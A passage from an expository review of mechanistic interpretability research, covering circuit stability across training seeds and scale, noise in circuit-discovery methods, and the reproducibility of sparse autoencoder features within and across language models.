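As in the MultiBERTs, measures of gender bias varied considerably between runs. But van der Wal and colleagues think this reflects unreliable tests more than real differences in bias. Testing each copy on more items would help to separate the two.

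To study the models' internals, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations. The seven properties included parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. The probes' accuracy rose at similar points in training for every seed, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000. This is evidence that the copies contain similar amounts of linguistic information, but not that they represent it in the same neurons or directions, because each model had its own probes. The researchers also measured the angles between probes at successive checkpoints of the same run, which shows how much a run changes over time rather than how much two runs differ.

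Two outlier runs of the largest model, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes during training and unusually low final accuracy. The researchers summarised each run by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and variance, and used a statistical model to divide training into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but the two outliers sometimes returned to an earlier state. They began to deviate long before their accuracy fell.

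How often a run was in each state explained 99% of the variance in final performance at this size. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because there were only ten runs and the two outliers account for much of the variance. Predicting final performance before training ended also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

A researcher who studied one of these outliers might attribute the effects of a failed run to the architecture. Comparing the outlier's accuracy with that of other runs would show that the run had failed. The variation in BERT's gender bias is harder to notice because the copies are almost equally accurate.

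### Circuits over training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) asked whether circuits stay the same as a model continues to train. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training.

One of their four tasks is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the drink, makes "John" the right answer. The researchers wanted to find the connections, or edges, between attention heads and MLP blocks that produce the change in the model's answer.

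They used a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which works in three steps:

1. It records how much the activation on each edge changes between the corrupted and the normal prompt.
2. It multiplies this change by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that activation, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The result estimates the edge's effect on the answer.
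3. It averages these scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Tigges and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all other edges carried activations from the corrupted prompt.

In the fully trained Pythia-160M, the circuit for this task has three stages. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. Others use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Finally, "name-mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output, while "copy suppression" heads make the repeated name less likely.

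Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 11 took over from the main "successor" head, which helps the model continue sequences such as numbers or weekdays. Performance stayed about the same.

The researchers tested whether the algorithm itself had changed by measuring how much of the task's performance depended on each of the three stages. In all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage, and they did not shift dramatically after the circuit had formed. The smallest of these models had no "duplicate token" heads, which helped to detect repeated names in the others.

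This is good evidence that the same three stages remain important throughout a run, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stays the same. The researchers derived the stages from the finished model and then looked for them at other checkpoints, so they could have missed an additional mechanism that was active only earlier. They analyzed only one task in this detail, and they caution that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

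They also compared lists of circuit components with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 components each that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. Larger models generally had more stable circuits, though the components could change considerably even late in training. Changes in circuit size may explain some of this instability. If one circuit has 50 components and another has the same 50 plus 50 more, the index is only 0.5.

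### A changed circuit or a noisy estimate

Two lists of edges can differ even when the model hasn't changed. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a limited sample of prompts, much as a poll estimates the views of a population. They kept three models fixed (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and varied the circuit-finding procedure.

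To measure how much the circuits depended on the sample of prompts, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, corrupting the input in different ways, and changing settings, such as whether scores were averaged by the mean or the median. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits. When they varied several settings at once for a task about comparing years, no method consistently gave more stable circuits than the others.

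Part of the instability comes from real differences between prompts rather than from approximate scoring. Méloux and colleagues also computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt in the task with two names, by replacing the edge's activation and rerunning the model. These effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, so an edge's average effect depends on which prompts are in the sample. EAP-IG and related methods add approximation errors. Choosing only the top edges then amplifies small differences, because an edge just below the cut-off is left out of the circuit entirely.

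Wu, Tonin and Cevher show in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that a better scoring method can remove some of this noise. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each point between the two prompts, even if the activation changes much more near some points than others. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes there.

For example, let x go from 0 to 1, and let the output be the sum of two branches. The first branch has activation x² and adds the square of that activation, x⁴, to the output. The second has activation x and adds 0.9x. Holding the first branch at its starting value would lower the final output by 1, and holding the second at its starting value would lower it by 0.9, so the first is more important.

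For the branch with activation x², the gradient is 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path. Its activation changes by 1, so EAP-IG scores it 0.67. The other branch scores 0.9, so EAP-IG ranks the two in the wrong order. CEAP gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks the branches of such a sum correctly.

They tested CEAP and EAP-IG by drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and comparing the circuits each method found. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. The model was the same each time, so this improvement came entirely from better estimation.

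Rephrasing the prompts, by contrast, split GPT-2 small's circuits for subject–verb agreement into two groups, according to the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. Noise can't easily explain this, because it would lower the overlap within groups too. The model seems to use different edges for different kinds of sentence, even when people would call the task the same.

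A comparison of two models could therefore go wrong if the mix of templates differs. Even for the same unchanged model, two researchers could report very different circuits if one drew prompts mostly from one group of templates and the other drew mostly from the second group. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase it in countless ways. Training models to have sparser connections didn't clearly solve the problem.

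Measures of a circuit's quality can be misleading too. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect and define the error as the ratio's distance from 1. If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.54, the error is 0.08. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.05, the error is 4, although the absolute difference is 0.04 in both cases. Wu and colleagues argue that extremely poor scores on single prompts often come from this division rather than from a bad circuit.

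Distinguishing a changed circuit from a noisy estimate requires knowing how much the estimate varies when the model stays the same. If circuits from an earlier and a later checkpoint overlap by 0.40, that is strong evidence of change when repeated prompt samples at each checkpoint give circuits that overlap by 0.90. It is little evidence when two samples at one of the checkpoints give circuits that overlap by only 0.45. The comparison should use the same mix of prompt templates and the same search settings at both checkpoints.

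### Comparing circuits between seeds

Even a reliable circuit can't be compared edge by edge with the circuit of a retrained copy. Head 6 of layer 4 remains the same component throughout one training run, even if its role changes, but it has no special relation to head 6 of layer 4 in a network trained from another seed. The same is true of neurons. Two copies could therefore use the same algorithm even if the Jaccard index between their circuits' edges is near zero.

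One solution is to match the heads first, for example by how they distribute their attention over the same text. Another, used by Tigges and colleagues, is to compare functions by measuring how much of each copy's performance depends on name movers or on heads that detect repeated names. This method needs no matching but could miss copies that solve the task in an unexpected way. Finding each copy's circuit from scratch, as well as testing for the known stages, would reduce that risk.

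Tigges and colleagues compared checkpoints and model sizes, but not runs that differed only in random seed. Checkpoints from one run share starting weights and early training, so their similarity doesn't show that a new run would arrive at the same algorithm. The similarity across sizes is more informative, since those models have different starting weights. But one run per size isn't enough to show how often a retrained model would arrive at a different algorithm.

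The PolyPythias allow a direct test at 160 million and 410 million parameters, two sizes at which Tigges and colleagues found the circuit for the task with two names. With ten runs per size, researchers could estimate how often each type of head appears and whether the outlier runs lack any type. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest using the suite to relate changes in the weights to how circuits form, but leave this to future work.

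The first obstacle to studying larger models is access to retrained copies. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B from different seeds, each on 210 billion tokens, but did not release the checkpoints. Those models are about 17 times the size of the largest PolyPythias, so comparing their circuits would show whether agreement between seeds changes with scale.

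## Sparse autoencoders retrained on the same model

SAEs would avoid the problem superposition causes for neuron matching if each feature had its own latent. But a second SAE trained from different starting weights might divide the same activations into different latents. Researchers test how often this happens by retraining the SAE on the same language model.

### How an SAE is built

Let h be an activation vector with d entries, such as the residual stream at one token. An SAE with F latents computes

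z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are the activations of the latents, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training lowers the loss

‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z),

where R is a penalty on activity and α controls its strength. The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

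SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep most of z at zero. A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the activations, called the L1 norm. The number of active latents varies from token to token. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets any value below it to zero.

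The SAE loss is not convex, so training can end in many different local optima. Paulo and Belrose see this as the mathematical reason retrained SAEs learn different latents, though they had expected the optima to share more latents than they did.

### Nine SAEs on Pythia

Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, using 8 billion tokens. They used a strict rule to match latents between two SAEs: a latent had to have the same partner for its encoder and decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the 32,768 latents in one SAE had a counterpart in the other by this rule. The similarities fell into two clusters. Some latents had a close counterpart, while others, which they call orphans, had an almost unrelated partner.

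They then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each SAE, this figure would be 1.3% (0.58⁸). Some latents must therefore recur very often and others hardly ever. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of SAEs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero.

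Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30% of their latents. Both the language model and the number of latents change in this comparison, so it doesn't show which of them lowers the overlap.

Many orphans are easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent from text that activates it, then tested how well the explanation predicted the latent's activity in other text. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. They chose such examples for their high scores, and latents that recurred in more SAEs generally scored higher. Still, anyone who trains only one SAE will probably miss some easily understood features.

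SAEs that start from the same random seed can seem to find more consistent features. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Another group had aligned Gemma Scope SAEs from neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably depended on the shared seed.

### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

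With only two SAEs, one can't tell whether an orphan is rare or happened to be missing from the second dictionary. To estimate how often each latent reappears, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time. All were trained on the same 1 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

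The researchers chose one SAE as the anchor. For each of its latents, they counted how many of the other N = 95 SAEs contained a similar direction:

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₛ 1[maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ⁽ˢ⁾) ≥ 0.7].

Here eᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i in the anchor, eⱼ⁽ˢ⁾ is the decoder direction of latent j in SAE s, and 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The average of p̂ over all latents was about 0.75.

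Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent reappears at least 91 times and an unstable one at most four times. They found that 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The paper describes two distinct regimes, but the other 38% of latents belong to neither. The overall average p̂ is 0.75, so these latents must reappear a little over 60% of the time on average.

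Stable and unstable latents tend to respond to different things. The automatic explanations of unstable latents often mention spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Explanations of stable latents more often describe phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Using only the explanations, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 latents.

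### Why 42% and 75% are not comparable

The 75% average p̂ and Paulo and Belrose's 42% both measure the share of one SAE's latents that have a counterpart in another, but they use different criteria for a match. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues also used nearest-counterpart rather than one-to-one matching, but this matters little here because one-to-one matching gave them almost the same set of matched latents.

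The SAEs also differed. Paulo and Belrose used a different language model, twice as many latents and eight times as much training data, and studied the output of an MLP block instead of the residual stream. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained some SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M. At layer 7, 57% of those latents were stable, which implies an average reappearance of at least 54%. So the base model and dictionary size don't seem to explain the whole gap. Measuring the effect of the matching rule would require applying both rules to the same SAEs.

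The 35% of latents found in only one of nine SAEs is also not comparable with the 10% that are unstable. If a latent has a 20% chance of reappearing in each other SAE, it has a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of being absent from all eight, and Paulo and Belrose would then count it as unique. Over 95 comparisons, the same latent would almost certainly reappear more than four times, so Gerasimov and colleagues would not count it as unstable.

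### What happens when unstable latents are removed

The failure of unstable latents to recur would matter less if they contributed little. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much they contribute by setting random groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents, which more than compensates for the difference in frequency.

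Removing stable latents reduced explained variance much more than removing other latents did. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the reconstruction without those latents replaced the model's residual stream.

This is good evidence that a typical unstable latent contributes little on ordinary text, but weaker evidence about any particular latent, because the test averages over all tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 could have a decisive effect on those tokens and hardly change the average loss. Gerasimov and colleagues also found signs that unstable latents help with reconstruction. When they built an SAE from latents that recur often and trained it a little further, some of its latents moved towards directions that recur less.

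### Size, sparsity and training time

Both groups found that TopK SAEs agree less when more latents are active at once. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
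| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, a ReLU SAE has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for a TopK SAE. When the two reconstruct about equally well (14.4% unexplained for ReLU and 13.8% for TopK), the ReLU SAE still has far fewer unstable latents, but it needs 91 active latents instead of 32. Its stability therefore comes with either worse reconstruction or less sparsity.

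Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds shared more latents than TopK SAEs did. This helps explain why earlier studies found more overlap. According to Paulo and Belrose, those studies used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries and found that more than 90% of latents recurred across seeds on GPT-2.

The evidence on dictionary size is mixed. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, larger dictionaries overlapped less. When Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the effect varied by model and layer. The share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

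Longer training reduces instability, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main set-up, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount. The stable share was still growing slowly.

### Different bases for the same subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often find the same region of activation space but cover it with different directions. An unstable latent may therefore be more than noise from one training run.

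For example, suppose an SAE has three latents in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any vector in the plane is a sum of at most two of them with non-negative weights. Rotating all three by 60° gives a second set that reconstructs every vector just as well, but each new latent has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest latent in the first set. At a threshold of 0.7, the two SAEs have no latents in common, although they cover the same plane.

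To look for something like this in GPT-2, the researchers estimated how many dimensions the decoder directions occupy. They used effective rank, which is high when a set of vectors spreads evenly over many dimensions. The effective rank of unstable latents was between 59% and 65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. The main dimensions occupied by one SAE's unstable latents also closely matched those occupied by other SAEs' unstable latents. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE worked about as well in another.

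So the unstable latents occupy a reproducible part of the space, but that part is "low-rank" only in a relative sense, because 59% of 768 is still about 450 dimensions. Two SAEs could easily cover the same 450-dimensional subspace without having any similar latents. Each SAE has roughly 1,600 unstable latents, and among 1,600 random directions in 450 dimensions, the closest to a given direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with it.

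Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether shared low-rank structure is enough to cause instability. They built artificial activations with d = 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane (rank r = 2). Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

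That result supports the proposed mechanism, but many of the unstable latents in the artificial data must have lain partly outside the plane, perhaps because they mixed features from the plane with others. If they had all lain within it, 20 latents spread over the plane in each SAE would nearly always have had a match, since a cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46° on either side. Even three evenly spaced latents in each SAE would have had one about three quarters of the time if their orientation were random. The researchers do report that the subspaces spanned by the unstable latents were more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

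The experiment shows one way instability can arise, but it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way. In the artificial data, the researchers partly recovered the 20 features by correcting the SAE's reconstruction errors and grouping the results. But this required knowing how many features to look for, and using the recovered directions did not improve the SAE's explained variance.

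### Curved concepts and larger dictionaries

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation. Some concepts vary continuously, and language models seem to represent them along curves or surfaces, called manifolds. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. Moving activations gradually from one day to the next changed the model's output gradually, so the shape appears to affect what the model does.

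An SAE can represent such a loop in two ways. A few latents can together span the subspace that contains the loop, in which case the same few are active everywhere along it. Or many latents can each respond to a short stretch of the loop. Both ways allow several equally good solutions, because a subspace has many bases and the loop can be divided into stretches at different points. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that this geometry naturally leads to instability across runs.

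They don't test that conclusion by retraining SAEs with different seeds, but their experiments show that SAEs often mix the two solutions. On artificial data, allowing more active latents also leads to many redundant latents for the same manifold, which fits the finding that TopK SAEs become less stable as k grows. However, the unstable latents in GPT-2 mostly respond to word fragments, which aren't obviously continuous concepts.

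Changing only the size of a dictionary can also change which latents it learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent it with one. Training that rewards using fewer active latents favours the nine-latent solution, even though "blue square" is less basic than "blue" and "square".

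Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, using eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope. Some latents improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction because they carried information it had missed. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated existing latents. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a latent for "blue square" resembles those for "blue" and "square".

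The researchers also trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs. One latent for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task. Their experiments varied size rather than seeds, but size could affect how much the seed matters. An SAE with room for only some combinations of colour and shape might learn "blue square" from one seed and "red circle" from another.

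### The random-transformer control

Clear explanations of an SAE's features don't establish that the SAE has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models of many sizes with SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. In many settings, the two groups had similar reconstruction quality and similar scores for their automatic explanations.

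A network with random weights still receives real text, and the same word tends to produce similar activations. An SAE can therefore have a latent for that word even though the network has learned nothing about it. An explanation such as "the word 'batch'" would then score well on both the trained and the random model.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated this control with GPT-2 and also measured stability. SAEs trained on the random model could again have high explanation scores, but hardly any of their latents were stable. This difference held across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Since the text, architecture and SAE settings were the same, the stable latents in the trained model must depend on what GPT-2 learned.

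Stability therefore provides useful evidence that isn't available from explanation scores. But it doesn't show that the model uses a latent in its computation, since an SAE could repeatedly find a pattern in the activations that has no effect on later layers. Interventions such as the removal test are better evidence that the model uses the latent.

### The PW-MCC score and its theory

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose reporting agreement between seeds as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the average similarity under the best one-to-one matching of decoder directions:

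PW-MCC = (1/F) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the directions in the two SAEs and π is a one-to-one matching. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of latents are shared. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, PW-MCC would be 0.8, but only half the latents would pass a threshold of 0.7.

Song and colleagues use a theorem about sparse codes to argue that high agreement is possible. The theorem applies to dictionaries that satisfy the "spark condition", meaning that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of vectors, they are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents.

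The theorem's conditions are far from those in practice. It uses a set of k·C(F, k)² vectors, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of F. For F = 16,384 and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ vectors, while Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. Real SAEs also don't reconstruct activations exactly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the data requirement on real models, and they treat high scores on those models as empirical evidence, not as a guarantee.

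The spark condition also rules out the kind of structure that Gerasimov and colleagues blame for instability. The three latents in the plane violate the condition because any two of them sum to the negative of the third. The theorem is therefore compatible with the subspace explanation. It is an open question whether real dictionaries satisfy the condition.

Song and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. When the dictionary had as many latents as there were features, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, and ReLU SAEs with 0.63. When it had twice as many latents, each TopK SAE still contained good matches for the true features (0.95), but the SAEs agreed less with one another (0.77). An SAE with spare latents can represent one feature in several nearly equivalent ways, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that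 a dictionary is wrong. With only a tenth as many latents as features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between SAEs fell to 0.60.

Song and colleagues then trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 latents each on layer 8 of Pythia 160M. Agreement was much higher for latents that activate often. In the TopK SAEs, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs of latents with similar directions also had similar automatically generated explanations.

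Their ranking of the designs contradicts the other two studies. TopK scored highest, at 0.82, and ReLU lowest, at 0.47. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK scored 0.79 and ReLU 0.57. JumpReLU's score changed most between the models, from 0.49 to 0.74.

Unused latents may explain part of the contradiction. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, including latents that never activate, and Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had more of these than their TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term to revive such latents. But for unused latents alone to bring the ReLU average down to 0.47, roughly half the dictionary would have to be unused, assuming that active ReLU latents matched as well as TopK ones and that unused latents had a cosine of about 0.15.

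Song and colleagues' choice of settings may also contribute to the disagreement. For each design, they reported results at the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, this was the sparsest setting they tried for both TopK and ReLU, and sparse TopK SAEs are more stable than others. Reporting PW-MCC for active latents only, at equal sparsity and explained variance, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

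### Comparing the remedies

The simplest way to reduce this instability is to use a different SAE design. Gerasimov and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents matched the explained variance of a TopK SAE with 80, and it reduced the share of unstable latents from 11.8% to 3.8%. That seems a small increase in active latents for the gain in stability, but Song and colleagues' low score for JumpReLU on Pythia suggests that the benefit may depend on the model or the training settings.

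When latents are ordered, the first few must reconstruct the activation reasonably well by themselves and later ones add detail, so the latents are no longer interchangeable. HierarchicalTopK similarly trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents. Compared with ordinary TopK at 64 active latents, it reduced the unstable share from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876. But nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones, as Matryoshka SAEs do, doesn't reliably improve agreement. In Song and colleagues' comparison on Pythia, Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.63, while a similar design without the nesting scored 0.77.

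Archetypal SAEs, developed for vision models, restrict latents to directions derived from typical examples in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text, so they excluded the method from their measurements. They also tried giving more weight in the loss to errors in directions where activations vary little. This reduced instability but substantially lowered explained variance.

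Another approach is to combine SAEs from several runs. Simple ensembles keep all the latents from every run, so the dictionary grows and still contains the unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. They trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million more tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from a modest number of runs.

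The pooled SAE did about as well as an ordinary one on other tests. Its average explanation score was 0.850, compared with 0.818 for the ordinary SAE, and its accuracy at predicting properties of the text from a single latent was 0.673, compared with 0.656. It scored slightly lower on two tests of how precisely one can change the model's behaviour through the SAE's latents, with 0.258 compared with 0.269 on one and 0.090 compared with 0.107 on the other.

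The main drawback of pooling is having to train all the source SAEs. Pooling also discards rare latents by design, and some of those might be interpretable, like the orphan latent for Supreme Court citations. A stricter test would build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs and check how many latents they share.

Researchers can use PW-MCC to choose between SAE settings that reconstruct equally well, though measuring it doesn't make an SAE more stable. It requires at least two training runs per setting, and matching 65,536 latents took Song and colleagues a few hours on an ordinary processor. Choosing by PW-MCC alone would be risky, because an SAE with too few active latents can be consistent and still miss features. Rare features are especially easy to overlook, since frequent latents agree best across seeds. Song and colleagues warn that these rare features could include ones for minority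 groups or languages with little training data.

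## Features shared between different models

Separately trained models don't share a coordinate system, so one can't compare their SAE latents by the angle between their directions. Their residual streams may also differ in dimension, as in Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and Gemma-2-9B, which has 3,584.

Researchers compare features between models by checking when latents activate on the same inputs, by fitting a map from one model's space to the other's, or by training a single dictionary on both models. All three methods are subject to the instability of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Training a joint dictionary can also create some of the agreement that researchers then measure.

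### Matching latents by when they activate

Li and colleagues' method of correlating activations also works for latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) reports that Bricken and colleagues compared individual latents of two one-layer toy models in 2023.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters. Mamba carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention heads. Both models were trained on the Pile and divide text into the same tokens, so they can be compared token by token.

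The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and each of Mamba's 24. For every Pythia latent, they then found the Mamba latent with the highest correlation over 1 million tokens. They also ran two easier comparisons, one with a Pythia trained from another seed and one with new SAEs trained on the same Pythia:

| Pythia's latents compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
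|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a retrained Pythia | SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

Retraining only the SAE lowers the average correlation between a latent and its best match by 0.19 from a perfect 1. Retraining the language model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by another 0.02. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the retrained Pythia. The effect of architecture may be slightly larger than 0.02, because Mamba has twice as many SAEs as Pythia, and having more candidates tends to produce a better match.

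How closely a latent matches one in another model depends on what it responds to. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark. Pairs with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The two latents in such a pair might respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Latents with no match above about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

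The many single-token matches make the average harder to interpret, because SAEs trained on a random transformer can also have single-token latents. Any two models given the same tokens could therefore share them. Matching Pythia's latents with those of an untrained network would show how much of the 0.74 comes from the text alone.

Wang and colleagues also compared the circuits that Transformers and Mamba use for induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. Transformers typically do this with two attention heads, one that attends to the previous token and one that uses this information to find B. The researchers replaced parts of Mamba's internal state with values computed from altered text and traced its induction mainly to the state in layer 17. A short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, combines A and B and writes the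 result into the state one position after B. They don't know why this happens one position late. They conclude that both models use the same algorithm, though the evidence is qualitative and comes from a single circuit.

### Comparing whole feature spaces

Two models' latents might also be arranged in similar ways, even if the latents themselves differ. The direction for "Monday" could be close to the one for "Tuesday" in both models, for instance. Lan and colleagues tested this in four steps:

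1. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated most with its own.
2. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with two measures that ignore rotation. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) removes directions of low variance and then looks for linear combinations that correlate across the two sets. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distances between latents in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.
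4. They shuffled the pairs and repeated the comparison to find the level expected by chance.

The SVCCA similarity score between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. Related latents were also arranged similarly in many cases. The score for 24 pairs related to emotions in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. But the score for 21 pairs related to countries in Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B was 0.39, which was not significantly above chance (p = 0.07).

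The shuffled baseline shows that correct pairing matters. But typically only about 20% of pairs passed the filters, so the 0.70 applies only to a selected minority of latents. The filters favour pairs with obviously related meanings, and removing pairs for punctuation and the like raised the scores considerably.

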